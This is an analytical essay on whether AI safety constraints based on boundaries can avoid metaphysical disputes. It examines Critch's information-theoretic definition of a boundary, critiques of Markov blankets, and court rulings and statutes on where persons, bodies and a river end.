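A discovery about composition would not be enough to justify a boundary-based constraint. Suppose someone proved that a patient is a genuine whole and that her skin marks its exact edge. An AI would still need a reason not to cut her, and that reason would have to involve something like her pain, her plans or her refusal. This is a fairly strong argument for basing the justification on what people care about. But what the constraint forbids could still depend on metaphysics, because a theory of what exists could affect how many beings have pains and plans.

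Another of Johnston's arguments bears on whether convention could settle what metaphysics leaves open. Johnston imagines beings just like persons, except that they survive slightly less psychological change than we do. If a person is nothing more than a body and a series of mental events, he thinks, then only our use of the word "person" makes us persons rather than these other beings. But he argues that how we use a word cannot ultimately make one kind of being worth protecting and the other not.

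Kowalczyk denies the first step because facts about persons might reduce to facts about bodies and minds independently of language, just as facts about bodies and minds do not depend on our naming them. He accepts the second step, that a fact cannot matter ultimately because of how we use some words, but only "outside of literature or law". This exception is large for a designer, because parliaments and courts draw lines around bodies, homes and countries, which gives people a new reason to respect those lines.

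## The mathematical definition of a boundary and what it leaves open

A designer who wants to avoid taking sides in metaphysics might hope to calculate the patient's boundary instead. Critch's definition is the most detailed attempt at this in the AI safety literature. It is stated in terms of variables and probabilities, without reference to parts or wholes, so nihilists, universalists and organicists could apparently all use it.

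### Critch's definition

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) requires a living system to have an approximate causal separation from its surroundings. Some features of its boundary must also carry influence outwards and others inwards, and the boundary and the inside must together make decisions that keep this arrangement going.

Critch's definition begins with the complete state of the world at time t, written Wₜ. These states form a Markov chain, meaning that each one depends, possibly with some randomness, only on the one before it. Critch also needs a probability distribution over the world's possible starting states. He knows this setup leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't think the omission makes the concept useless.

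He then divides the state of the world into four:

- V, the viscera, is the state of the inside. For a patient, this might be the state of her brain and other organs.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the viscera mainly control, such as the movements of her hands and lips. Critch interprets these as actions.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the features that the environment mainly controls, such as the light on her retinas and the pressure on her skin. He interprets these as perceptions.
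- E, the environment, is the state of everything else.

Together the four must describe the whole world without counting anything twice. They do not have to be separate regions of space.

With a perfect boundary, the environment would affect the viscera only by way of P, and the viscera would affect the environment only by way of A. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measures the leakage with mutual information, which is the number of bits that learning one variable tells you, on average, about another. Conditional mutual information, written Mut(X; Y | Z), is what X and Y still tell you about each other once you know Z. Critch's two measures are:

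Infil = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil = Agg over t ≥ 0 of Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

"Agg" stands for some way of combining the time steps, such as an average or a maximum. Suppose you know everything about the patient now, including what is reaching her senses, and you want to predict her state at the next time step. Infiltration is how much your prediction would improve if you also knew the state of the operating theatre. Exfiltration is how much knowing her internal state would improve your prediction of the theatre's next state if you already knew the current state of the theatre and of her boundary.

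The last part of the definition concerns decisions. A decision rule, in Critch's sense, takes the present V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. It ignores E, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Critch scores a rule by its description error, the gap between its predictions and what the system does. He stresses that this does not measure how good the system's decisions are. If a rule fits well over a period, the boundary has stayed fairly intact and the system's own choices haven't destroyed the arrangement. The environment must also be hospitable enough. Critch describes the environment with a corresponding "situation rule", which predicts the next P and E and works only if exfiltration is low.

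This lets Critch describe permission. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule leads it to open its membrane, Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary but not violated it. A patient who decides to have an operation is in a similar position to Bailey.

The decision rule also has to identify much of the harm, because infiltration does not measure it. If the variables follow regions of space and the time steps are short, a knife has to pass through the skin before it reaches anything deeper. Its influence then enters through P, as light and sound do, so infiltration can stay close to zero during a stabbing. The stabbing counts against the attacker because it ends the process that the patient's decision rule described. A constraint that only limited infiltration would therefore miss some of the most obvious violations,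 and it would also miss brainwashing by conversation, since words arrive through the senses.

### Counting bits and coordinating

In the next part of his sequence, Critch argues that boundaries are more objective than preferences, because different observers can often verify a boundary by counting bits of mutual information but have to infer preferences from behaviour. One reader replied that preferences are also facts about the world and that a program's preferences might be clear from its source code, but granted that human preferences usually aren't directly visible.

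Critch also conjectures that when living systems form colonies, they tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries. He thinks respect for boundaries may be a "Schelling" concept, one that parties can converge on without discussion because it stands out. Mutual information and causation mean the same to everyone, so he expects very different beings to agree more easily on norms stated in those terms than on idiosyncratic preferences. As an example of how widely people accept such a norm, he cites the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethical principles that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of human research subjects.

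He labels all this speculation, and he offers no proof, though he thinks there is a theorem to find. The Belmont Report is also weak evidence for the mathematical part of the conjecture, because it shows that people value autonomy and consent but doesn't show that they identify persons by information flow.

A commenter under *«Boundaries», Part 3a* suspects that Critch has the explanation backwards, and that people set boundaries because boundaries help them coordinate. A baby acquires boundaries gradually between conception and adulthood, and a person who dies over several years gradually loses them. Two people locked in a tiny closet have to get along without personal space. The commenter would ask which boundaries suit a situation instead of taking them as given. On that view, boundaries are conventions, and mutual information might describe them without explaining why anyone respects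 them.

### Four bits in a ring

An invented world of four bits is small enough to test how much the counting can settle. The bits E, P, V and A form a ring. At every tick, P copies E, V copies P, A copies V and E copies A. At the start, all sixteen combinations are equally likely.

The next V will be the present P, and the next A will be the present V. You can therefore predict both exactly from the present V, A and P, and learning E adds nothing, so infiltration is zero. The next P will be the present E, and the next E will be the present A, so exfiltration is also zero and V has a perfect boundary by Critch's measures.

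If all the labels move one place round the ring, so that the bit formerly called P becomes E, and so on, both measures are still zero, because every bit copies its neighbour. The same is true after a second and a third move. There are 24 ways to attach four labels to four bits, and the other 20 all leak a full bit in at least one direction, so the measures rule out most divisions. But each of the four that remain makes a different bit the inside, so two observers could calculate both measures correctly and still disagree about which bit to protect.

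Moving the labels two places exchanges V with E and A with P, which swaps the inside with the outside. This is possible in any world, and it turns Critch's formula for infiltration into his formula for exfiltration. So if a patient has a boundary that leaks in neither direction, the rest of the universe has one too, with the patient as its environment.

The decision-making requirement does not break the tie in the ring. The rule "the next V is P, and the next A is V" always describes the system perfectly. It is the same rule wherever the labels are, so no stricter standard for what counts as a decision could favour one bit over another.

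The ring is unusually symmetrical, and few people would call copying a decision. A rule about gathering evidence and choosing actions would fit a patient much better than it would fit the rest of the universe. The requirement could then distinguish the two, but only after someone had said which rules count as making decisions. Critch leaves this open, and suggests anything from updating beliefs by Bayes' theorem to settling for an outcome that is good enough. Without such a restriction, a rock may qualify. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock's boundaries are reasonably clear and generally outlast those of living things.

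Small disturbances cause a different problem. Suppose V copies E instead of P one time in ten, at random, so that it now depends directly on the environment. In the first step, someone who knows P has 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the next V, and learning E reduces this to 0.234 bits. Infiltration is the difference, about 0.052 bits.

This breaks the tie, but against V. Moving the labels one place in either direction makes both measures zero again, because the disturbed bit becomes part of the boundary. It is then either P, which may receive influence from both A and E, or A, which may receive influence from both V and P. An AI that protected whichever division leaked least would respond to the interference by concluding that the disturbed bit had never been the inside. A designer would have to fix the division beforehand and require the AI to keep to it.

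### What the formula needs from outside

The measures give a number only after someone has made several choices, the most important being which variables to use. In the undisturbed ring, we can replace V with a new variable that records whether V and E differ. Together with A, P and E, the new variable still describes the whole world exactly, so Critch's conditions permit it. But the next A now depends on the new variable and E together, and infiltration rises from zero to one bit although nothing in the world has changed. The new variable is odd, a little like the philosophers' object made of a hand and a distant shoe, but the formula doesn't exclude it. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language summary of Critch's definition, says in a footnote that it is unclear how to specify the environment in advance, except that it should turn out to be roughly everything other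 than the human.

The time step matters too. Critch says future work could add a parameter for it, but he doesn't think it crucial. In the ring, though, changing the time step can completely change the answer, as the table shows for observers who look at the same undisturbed world at different intervals.

| Ticks between observations | Infiltration with the original labels | Labellings that leak in neither direction, out of 24 |
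|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 8 |
| 3 | 1 bit | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 24 |

After two ticks, the value that was in E has passed through P and reached V. An observer who did not see it in P counts it as an intrusion. After four ticks, every value is back where it started, so nothing seems to influence anything else and every labelling passes. Observers could avoid both problems by looking often enough to catch each influence as it crosses the boundary, but to know how often to look, they would need to know where the boundary is and how fast influences cross it.

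The definition also leaves open how to combine the steps. In the disturbed ring, whenever V copies E, the old value of P disappears and the value of E gains an extra copy. Eventually all four bits are the same and stay that way, so infiltration averaged over all time is zero, although its maximum is about 0.05 bits. A safety rule based on the average could miss a large but brief intrusion, while one based on the maximum could miss leakage spread over many steps.

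Somebody must also set a tolerance, since no real body is perfectly sealed. With a limit of 0.06 bits, the disturbed V passes in the first step, but with a limit of 0.05 it fails. One response is to treat boundaries as a matter of degree. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) assigns each point in space a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a local blanket makes inside and outside independent. This may better describe bodies that are imperfectly sealed. But an AI either makes an incision or doesn't, so a constraint based on this number would still need a threshold.

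The number of bits may be infinite for quantities that vary continuously. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, study conditional mutual information when some variables completely determine another. An exact position has infinitely many digits, so if the exact position of an atom in the patient depends even slightly on that of an atom in the theatre, learning the second can supply infinitely many bits about the first. A breath on the patient and a blow to the patient would then get the same score. Random noise or rounding makes the number finite, but the designer has to decide how much to round.

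The count also depends on probabilities, so two observers who start with different knowledge can get different counts. If you already know the exact state of the ring, learning E tells you nothing, and all 24 labellings pass. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out more generally that in a model updated with complete information about the world, any set of variables is trivially a Markov blanket.

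Critch's claim about verification is therefore true for observers who agree on the variables, the time step, the starting probabilities, the method of combining steps and the tolerance. They will get the same result, and anyone can check their arithmetic. That's an advantage over arguing about what somebody prefers. But nobody can record the fully detailed world states in Critch's formulas, so observers would have to use simplified variables, a case he leaves for later. Software that searches for blankets also needs a set of variables to start from.

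Newer mathematics also assumes a division from the start. In *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles*, Sakthivadivel (2026) considers random systems already divided into an exterior, a boundary and an interior, sometimes with the boundary split into a sensor and an actuator. He asks when the probabilities of their histories separate, given a conditioning history, and how various measures of information can detect this. A designer could use his results to check whether a proposed division holds over time, but not to decide which division to propose.

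### Garrabrant's objections

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, called Critch's post his favourite reading on the forum in the past year. He agreed that a boundary should screen off an agent's viscera from its environment, but disputed several details in the comments under *«Boundaries», Part 3a*.

Garrabrant and Critch discussed how to split the boundary into an active part (A) and a passive part (P). Garrabrant proposed that A should be the smallest part of the boundary containing all the information that flows from the viscera (V), and P the smallest part containing all the information that flows from the environment (E), which would allow A and P to overlap. Critch replied that his definition already allowed an active feature to be slightly passive. Given a list of fine-grained boundary features, he would use the Shapley value, a method from game theory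 for sharing out credit, to work out whether V or E has more control over each feature, and no feature would appear in both A and P.

Garrabrant conceded that he had been responding to an old draft and that the post already said roughly what he wanted. He still found a clean split unrealistic, because some features may be controlled by both the viscera and the environment, and others by neither. Skin temperature seems a good example of shared control, since it depends on the patient's circulation and on the room. Critch can assign it to one side by calculation, but he acknowledged the question of how to divide the boundary into features in the first place.

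Garrabrant would also have the boundary belong to both the agent and the environment, as the place where they meet. More fundamentally, he wanted to treat viscera, boundaries and environments as features of the world rather than as sets of nodes in a diagram, and he disliked models in which a thing persists along a single line of time. He admitted that his own mathematical framework could not yet represent the direction of information flow, so he had no replacement for Critch's model. In his recorded replies, Critch does not address these last points, though his definition does allow variables that match no particular region of space.

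### The grasshopper

An argument that Demski published in 2023 and credited to Sam Eisenstat also concerns persistence through time. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* presents a version of it with a grasshopper. The example uses a causal diagram with one node for the physical state of each small region of space at each moment. A Markov blanket in this diagram is a fixed set of nodes, but the grasshopper may hop left or right depending on what it senses. A blanket drawn around the regions on the left will enclose empty air whenever the grasshopper goes right. A blanket drawn around the regions on both sides will always enclose something that isn't the grasshopper.

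A blanket depends on the probabilities in the model, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps on one occasion doesn't help. You could instead use a model with a node for the grasshopper itself, wherever it goes, but Demski argued that you have then already identified the grasshopper and don't need a blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this idea of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes two others independent, even one that doesn't correspond to a fixed set of nodes. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is a valid variable, wherever that surface is. Demski accepted this and now says the argument relied on a mistaken assumption that blankets must relate neatly to a causal model. He also added an exception for non-causal blankets to the title of his post.

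Part of the objection survived, and Wentworth himself thought that the simplest version of the idea still lacked a way to specify where the agent is. Demski noted that a blanket made from arbitrary variables may lose the causal properties that Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. Another commenter answered that Critch already lets the boundary be a function of the state of the world, so it can move when the grasshopper does. But Critch's definition can accommodate the grasshopper only if someone supplies that function. For example, to write down "the temperature of this patient's skin, wherever she is", you need a rule for picking out her skin in every situation, including after she has shed some of it.

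Martin Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) deals with movement differently. It treats an entity as a pattern across space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. The pattern can follow the grasshopper because it does not have to occupy the same variables at each moment. This comes much closer to answering van Inwagen's question than Critch's definition does, because it states a condition under which several things form a unit. But Biehl also begins with a chosen set of variables and their probabilities.

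### The emperor's new blankets

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have had a larger version of the same argument about the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle is, roughly, that living things persist by keeping their sensations unsurprising, and he uses Markov blankets to separate an organism from its surroundings. Critch had finished a second draft before he discovered how closely this work resembled his own diagrams. He does not accept Friston's assumption that organisms minimise surprise. He thinks they survive by continuing to function as decision-makers, and that many settle for good enough.

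Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish two uses of the Markov blanket concept. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the ordinary statistical kind and belongs to a model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, like a cell membrane. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets in statistics does not justify belief in Friston blankets, which need further metaphysical assumptions.

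One of their examples is Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, in which particles attract and repel one another until they form a blob. Friston drew up a network of which particles affected which. He had to choose an inside before he could identify a blanket, and he chose the eight most densely connected nodes. On a plot of the particles, the blanket around them looks like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the forces were short-range and so the particles next to the inside were bound to be the ones that affected it. They also object that Friston gave no reason for including electrochemical influences in the network but leaving out the simulation's mechanical forces.

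The knee-jerk reflex illustrates the gap between blankets and bodies. A command from a patient's brain or a tap from a doctor's hammer can activate the nerve cells in her spine that make her leg kick. If you take the brain's command as the inside, its Pearl blanket includes its effects and the other causes of those effects. The hammer is one of these other causes, so it becomes part of the patient's boundary. If you take the spinal cells as the inside instead, the boundary includes anyone who might move her leg by kicking it.

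Critch's measures largely avoid this problem. A Pearl blanket includes the other causes of a variable's effects because learning an effect makes its separate causes informative about each other. Critch always predicts the next moment from the present one, so he doesn't have to include the hammer for that reason. He also distinguishes influence going in from influence coming out.

Bruineberg and colleagues' more general complaint, that independence is relative to a model, still applies to him. In their diagram, the hammer acts directly on the spinal cells. With those cells as V and the hammer as E, the tap counts as infiltration. In reality the hammer stretches a tendon, which sends a signal to the spine. If you add the tendon to the model as part of P, the same tap counts as perception instead of infiltration. They conclude that such blankets "cannot simply be 'detected' in some objective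 way", because where they lie depends partly on the modeller's choices.

The journal published 35 commentaries alongside the article. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a realist view, on which the structure of a good model can tell us about the structure of the world. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who infers that blankets are unreal merely because they appear in models, since electrons appear in models too. Another commentator argued that we should not expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to think of blankets as mere tools. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) holds that Bruineberg and colleagues do not go far enough, because Friston blankets fail to do what was promised even for someone who accepts them as a theoretical construct. In their response,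 *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and Dewhurst discuss what using Friston blankets commits one to metaphysically and what such blankets could explain.

A realist can also accept that there are many boundaries, as the philosopher Andy Clark does. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, he argues that living things have blankets that are neither unique nor fixed, which suits his view that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Researchers who design computer interfaces also find it useful to be able to choose among boundaries. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) describes several ways to model a person using a machine. Either the person or the machine can be the agent, with the other as part of its environment. The agent can also be an interface between them, with both person and machine outside it.

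Realism therefore helps a safety designer less than it might seem to. Clark or an interface designer can accept several correct boundaries and use whichever one suits the question. But a safety constraint has to protect particular boundaries, and if the person and the machine both have real ones, being real is no reason to protect the person's boundary over the machine's.

### Composition and the choice of variables

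Critch's definition does not answer the special composition question. A nihilist can let V stand for the positions of simples arranged in a certain way, and an organicist can let it stand for the state of an organism. If they use the same physical quantities and the same probabilities, they will calculate the same infiltration and prohibit the same AI actions. The constraint is therefore verdict-neutral once all the choices are fixed, and it can also be reason-neutral if the reasons for those choices do not depend on a theory of composition.

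Without those choices, the definition allows too many candidates, much as universalism allows too many objects. A prohibiting rule that covered every division with low leakage would have to protect rocks, and would have to protect the rest of the universe from the patient as well as the patient from it. A minimising rule would have to count overlapping divisions whose number depends on the variables and the tolerance. Critch restricts his definition to living systems, which helps, but the ring suggests that his formal conditions do not capture that restriction by themselves.

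A designer who chooses the variables so that V follows one patient, wherever she goes and whatever cells she loses, has decided which things to treat as belonging together. In practice, this decision serves the same purpose as an answer to the composition question, but it isn't a claim about what exists. The designer might choose V because the patient can suffer and refuse, because the law recognises her body, or because an AI can reliably find it. The dispute about composition would return only if the designer chose V because they believed organisms are the only true wholes.

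## Court rulings and statutes on where a protected thing ends

A designer who must decide what to protect before calculating any boundary might look to the law for an answer. Judges and legislators have long had to decide where people, property and lives end, usually when money, a prison sentence or an operation depended on the answer. In a Texas case about a dinner plate and an English case about conjoined twins, the judges reached their decisions without a theory of what makes something a whole. New Zealand's Parliament declared a river to be a single whole, but only for some purposes. In an English homicide case and in the American law of death, people relied on disputed claims about organisms.

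### Custom and common sense

Emmit Fisher, a mathematician at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center, went to a one-day meeting at a Houston hotel. As he was about to get his food at the buffet lunch in the hotel's Brass Ring Club, the club's manager snatched the plate from his hand and shouted that the club could not serve him because he was black. The manager never touched him, and Fisher did not claim to have feared injury. He testified that the scene, in front of his associates, had embarrassed and hurt him.

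Fisher sued for battery, which is, roughly, an intentional and unwanted contact with someone's person. A jury awarded him $400 for the humiliation and $500 to punish the manager's malice, but the trial judge overrode the jury. An appeal court agreed with the judge, because there had been no physical contact and no fear of any. The remaining question was whether Fisher's person extended to the plate.

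In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel, Inc.* (1967), the Texas Supreme Court held that snatching a plate from a man's hand was battery, and it restored the full $900 award. The court relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which extends the protection to objects so close to the body that people customarily treat them as part of the person, such as clothing, a cane or anything directly grasped by the hand. Under the Restatement, battery is essentially an offence to dignity, so it does not require contact with the victim's actual body.

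Fisher's damages for humiliation depended on this extension of the boundary. In 1953 the same court had refused to recognise a separate wrong of interfering with someone's peace of mind, so he could recover money for humiliation only if it came with some other wrong, such as a battery. If the manager had shouted the same words without touching the plate, the hotel would probably have owed nothing.

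The judges never asked whether Fisher and the plate made up a further object. A universalist would say that they did, and that the plate and the manager did too. A nihilist would deny both. Neither answer helps to determine where Fisher's person ended for the purposes of the ruling, which depended on how people ordinarily regard a plate in someone's hand. The ruling is therefore verdict-neutral and reason-neutral, and it rests on convention. Under this convention, a person can extend beyond the skin. An AI waiter whose only rule was to keep out of people's bodies could have snatched the plate without breaking that rule, but a rule against touching anything in a guest's hand would prevent it from ever helping a guest with a full tray. The court avoided the second problem by also requiring the contact to be offensive.

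Custom gave the Court of Appeal less help in *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001). The twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, had one connected body below the abdomen, but each had her own brain, heart, lungs, arms and legs. Mary's heart and lungs were too weak to keep her alive, so she depended on Jodie's heart, which pumped blood to both of them through a shared artery. Doctors expected Jodie's heart to fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, and both girls would then die. If surgeons separated them, Jodie would probably have a fairly normal life, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, who were devout Roman Catholics, would not consent to killing one daughter to save the other. The hospital asked the courts whether it could lawfully operate without their consent.

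Everyone in the lower court had assumed there were two patients. Some academic commentators had questioned this, so the appeal judges asked the lawyers to address it. Lord Justice Ward's answer takes up little more than a page of a very long judgment. The doctors all agreed that the twins were separate individuals, with two hearts and two brains, who were awake at different times and fed differently. Ward concluded that to deny that Mary was alive, or that there were two persons, would be contrary to "common sense and to everyone's sensibilities", so he thought it unnecessary to examine the law in any depth.

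Earlier judges had said that a child is born alive if it breathes through its own lungs, without drawing any of its power of living from its mother. Mary could not live by her own lungs, so she seemed to fall outside this definition. Ward replied that the judge who had most recently used it was surely not thinking of conjoined twins. He added that Mary no longer depended on her mother, and that her dependence on Jodie was no reason for the law to contradict the doctors.

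The number of persons was crucial, because if there had been only one, the operation would have removed failing tissue from a child who stood to gain from it, and the only obstacle would have been the parents' refusal. But counting persons does not answer the special composition question. Ward headed his discussion with the question of whether this was "a fused body of two separate persons", so he could have accepted a single body. He counted persons by their brains, hearts and patterns of waking, and a nihilist could use the same signs to find two sets of simples arranged personwise. An animalist would have to count organisms, and would probably still get two, since each girl had a full set of vital organs. The two methods could give different answers for twins with two heads and almost everything else in common, since most people would say that they are two persons, but it is much less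 clear that they are two organisms. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has used twins like these to argue against animalism.

The judges all allowed the operation but gave different reasons. Ward compared it to defending Jodie against a fatal threat, because Mary was draining her blood. Lord Justice Robert Walker thought the operation would be in both twins' interests, partly because it would give Mary the bodily integrity that was her right. Ward called that benefit "wholly illusory", since Mary would be dead before she could enjoy it. Surgeons separated the twins that November, and Jodie survived.

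A rule that only forbade crossing a boundary without permission would have changed the outcome. Neither girl could consent and their parents had refused, so an AI surgeon following it would have had to let both die. This would have been true even if everyone had agreed on how many persons there were and which tissue belonged to whom.

### A river that is one thing for some purposes

New Zealand's legislators answered a question about composition, at least on paper. Under section 12 of the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, the river is "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and includes all its physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 makes it a legal person, with the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. The parliamentary commentary on the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill* describes the measure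 as unusual for this reason.

The wording comes from the Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people with ancestral ties to the river. According to the New Zealand Government's *Whanganui River Deed of Settlement* (2014), they regard the river as a living being and an indivisible whole. The Act settles their historical claims against the Crown and records the Crown's apology. A member of Parliament could vote for the Act to keep an agreement, whatever they believed about rivers, much as Sunstein's judges can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory.

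The whole includes the tributaries, and the lakes and wetlands that connect to the river only from time to time. It also includes the bed, which is the land the water covers at its fullest flow without overtopping the banks, along with the subsoil below and the air above.

For other purposes, however, Parliament treated the parts of the river it had called indivisible separately. The Act gave the river ownership of the parts of its bed that the Crown had owned, but not of the roads, railway infrastructure and other structures there, nor of the water or the fish. Existing private property rights continue. Two people, one nominated by iwi with interests in the river and the other on behalf of the Crown, hold an office called Te Pou Tupua and act in the river's name. People may need their consent to use the bed, but not to take water, dam it or discharge into it. For tax purposes, the river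 and the office count as the same person.

If a philosopher proved that rivers are not wholes, the river would still own its bed and its two representatives would still have their jobs, because Parliament enacted both. Parliament's declaration that the river is a whole also has legal effects. Officials who use powers under certain other Acts must recognise and provide for the river's status, and they may treat it as a determining factor. An official deciding on works in a small tributary therefore has a legal reason to consider the whole river, even if they privately think that "the river" is a convenient name for a lot of water. Parliament stipulated an answer about composition, and these effects depend only on that stipulation.

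The Act also sets rules for how the river's boundary moves. Moving things troubled attempts to define boundaries mathematically, as in Demski's example of a grasshopper that hops out of any blanket drawn around fixed regions of space. Under the Act, if the river shifts its course onto certain Crown land, ownership of that land passes to the river. If it abandons a stretch of bed that the Crown used to own, the land goes back to the Crown, unless another law or the ordinary rules about shifting riverbanks determine who owns it. Lawyers can apply these provisions because they already know how to identify the river by its water and banks.

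### Disputed claims about organisms

In the English homicide case, a man stabbed a woman who was between 22 and 24 weeks pregnant with his child. She recovered, but went into labour about 17 days later. The baby, whom the judges called S, was born alive but very premature, and died after 121 days because her lungs had not developed properly. The knife had also cut S before birth, but nobody could show that this wound contributed to her death. The man had already pleaded guilty to wounding the mother, and after S died, prosecutors charged him with murdering S.

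Several rules of English law bore on the charge. Someone who kills while intending to cause serious injury commits murder, even if they did not mean to kill. Under the doctrine of transferred malice, courts treat an attacker who aims at one person and hits another as if they had aimed at the second. A fetus cannot be the victim of murder, but a child who is born alive and then dies of something done before birth can be.

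The trial judge thought the man had committed neither murder nor manslaughter against S, and told the jury to acquit. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to review the point of law, and the court disagreed with the trial judge. It held that the law treats a fetus as part of its mother, like her arm or leg, until it exists independently, so an intention to seriously injure the mother would suffice for murder if the child later died.

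The House of Lords, then the final court of appeal, rejected this in *Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1994* (1997). Lord Mustill wrote, "The mother's leg was part of the mother; the foetus was not." He described the two as organisms living in symbiosis, noted that S and her mother had different genes, and called their relationship a bond and not an identity. Lord Hope added that doctors can now create an embryo outside the body and place it in the womb. He thought this showed that the embryo is a separate organism from the start.

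These arguments are weaker than the judges' confidence suggests. A transplanted kidney has different genes from the patient who receives it and existed outside her, but many people would say that it becomes part of her. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma, in *Were You a Part of Your Mother?* (2019), argues that biology gives considerable support to the view that the fetus is part of the pregnant organism. Mustill argued more convincingly that a fetus does not have to share its mother's legal personality just because it is not yet a legal person. It could be neither a person nor a part of one, and he preferred to treat it as a unique kind of organism that does not fit rules made for independent people.

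The Lords then held that the man could not be guilty of murder. Because they treated mother and fetus as separate, a murder conviction required two transfers of intention: from the mother to the fetus, and from the fetus to the child it would become. Mustill thought this strained a doctrine that already had no sound basis. If he had believed that the fetus was part of the mother, only one transfer would have been needed. That would have made a murder conviction more likely, but he might still have refused to extend the doctrine.

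The Lords answered that manslaughter was possible, and the same dispute made no difference to that answer. Lord Hope asked whether the man had intentionally done something unlawful, whether it was likely to harm somebody, and whether it had caused a death. The stabbing was likely to harm the mother, and S was the person who died. All of this holds whether S was part of her mother or a separate organism at the time.

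For the murder charge, the judges had to connect an intention with the right victim, which raised the question of whether the fetus was part of the mother, whereas for manslaughter they traced a dangerous act to its result. A boundary-based constraint that forbids acts likely to cause injury could similarly protect the future child without taking a position on whether the fetus is part of the mother. But an AI surgeon might still need to know whose permission an operation on the fetus requires.

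American law on death relied more heavily on a claim about wholes, although the statute doesn't mention one. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* reproduces the wording of the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1980 model law that each state could adopt. Under the Act, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must decide according to "accepted medical standards".

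Before the Act, states had different laws or none. *Defining Death Anew* describes a general discomfort with the idea that one of two identical patients could be dead and the other alive because they were in different states. Morris Abram, who chaired the presidential commission that supported the Act, wanted the same basic rule for who is dead to apply nationwide. The standard has since spread to all 50 states with some variations, according to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*. The main exception is New Jersey, where someone with a religious objection can require doctors to use the older heart-and-lung test.

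The stakes for a boundary-based constraint are very high when a patient's brain has stopped working but she lies on a ventilator with a beating heart and warm skin. If she is dead, a surgeon with the right permission may take out her heart to save someone else, but removing it would kill her if she is still alive.

Abram's commission argued in its 1981 report, *Defining Death*, that the loss of the brain should count as death because the brain coordinates the other organs. Without it, the commission said, a ventilator keeps only a collection of organs going, not an organism as a whole. This resembles van Inwagen's view that things compose something only when their activities constitute a life. In van Inwagen's terms, the commission was saying that the activities of a brain-dead patient's organs no longer constitute a life.

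Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist who had once defended brain death, gathered evidence against this. In a 1998 paper in the journal *Neurology*, he reported about 175 cases in which the body of someone diagnosed as brain-dead had survived for at least a week. One boy, who had lost his brain function to meningitis at age four, was still alive by the older standard more than 14 years later. In *The Brain and Somatic Integration* (2001), Shewmon noted that with a ventilator and ordinary nursing, such bodies can fight infections, heal wounds, grow in proportion, go through puberty and, in some cases, carry a pregnancy for months. He concluded that an organism's unity comes from the interaction of all its parts, and that the brain improves this unity but doesn't create it.

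Critics doubted that doctors had properly confirmed brain death in all of Shewmon's cases, and one can argue that nurses and machines did some of the coordinating. But a handful of good cases is enough to damage the claim that a body without a working brain must become a collection of separate organs. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics accepted much of the objection, though most of its members kept the brain standard and defended it on different grounds. They argued that a living organism must work to preserve itself through exchange with its surroundings, above all by the drive to breathe, and that a patient with no brain function has stopped doing so. Their argument resembles Critch's idea that a living system's own decisions help maintain its boundary. Defenders of Shewmon can answer that these patients' lungs still absorb oxygen and their wounds still close, which looks like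 exchange and self-preservation too.

As worded, the Act is largely verdict-neutral, because doctors look for brain functions and would find the same ones if nihilism were true. But the commission's justification wasn't reason-neutral, and a different view of the organism could have led legislators to write a different law. Someone who thinks death is the end of the organism and agrees with Shewmon about when that happens should reject the brain standard. Someone who cares about the permanent loss of consciousness may keep a version of it without making any claim about organisms. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* mentions that some legal scholars have recommended openly calling brain death a legal fiction that is useful because it draws a clear line.

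The wording also causes trouble, because in some patients who meet the usual clinical tests, part of the brain still regulates hormones, so not "all functions" have stopped. Lewis and colleagues, writing for a committee of the American Academy of Neurology, argued that the Act's drafters had deliberately left the clinical criteria to the medical profession. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* objects that Lewis and colleagues confuse the criteria for death, which the statute sets, with the tests doctors use to check them.

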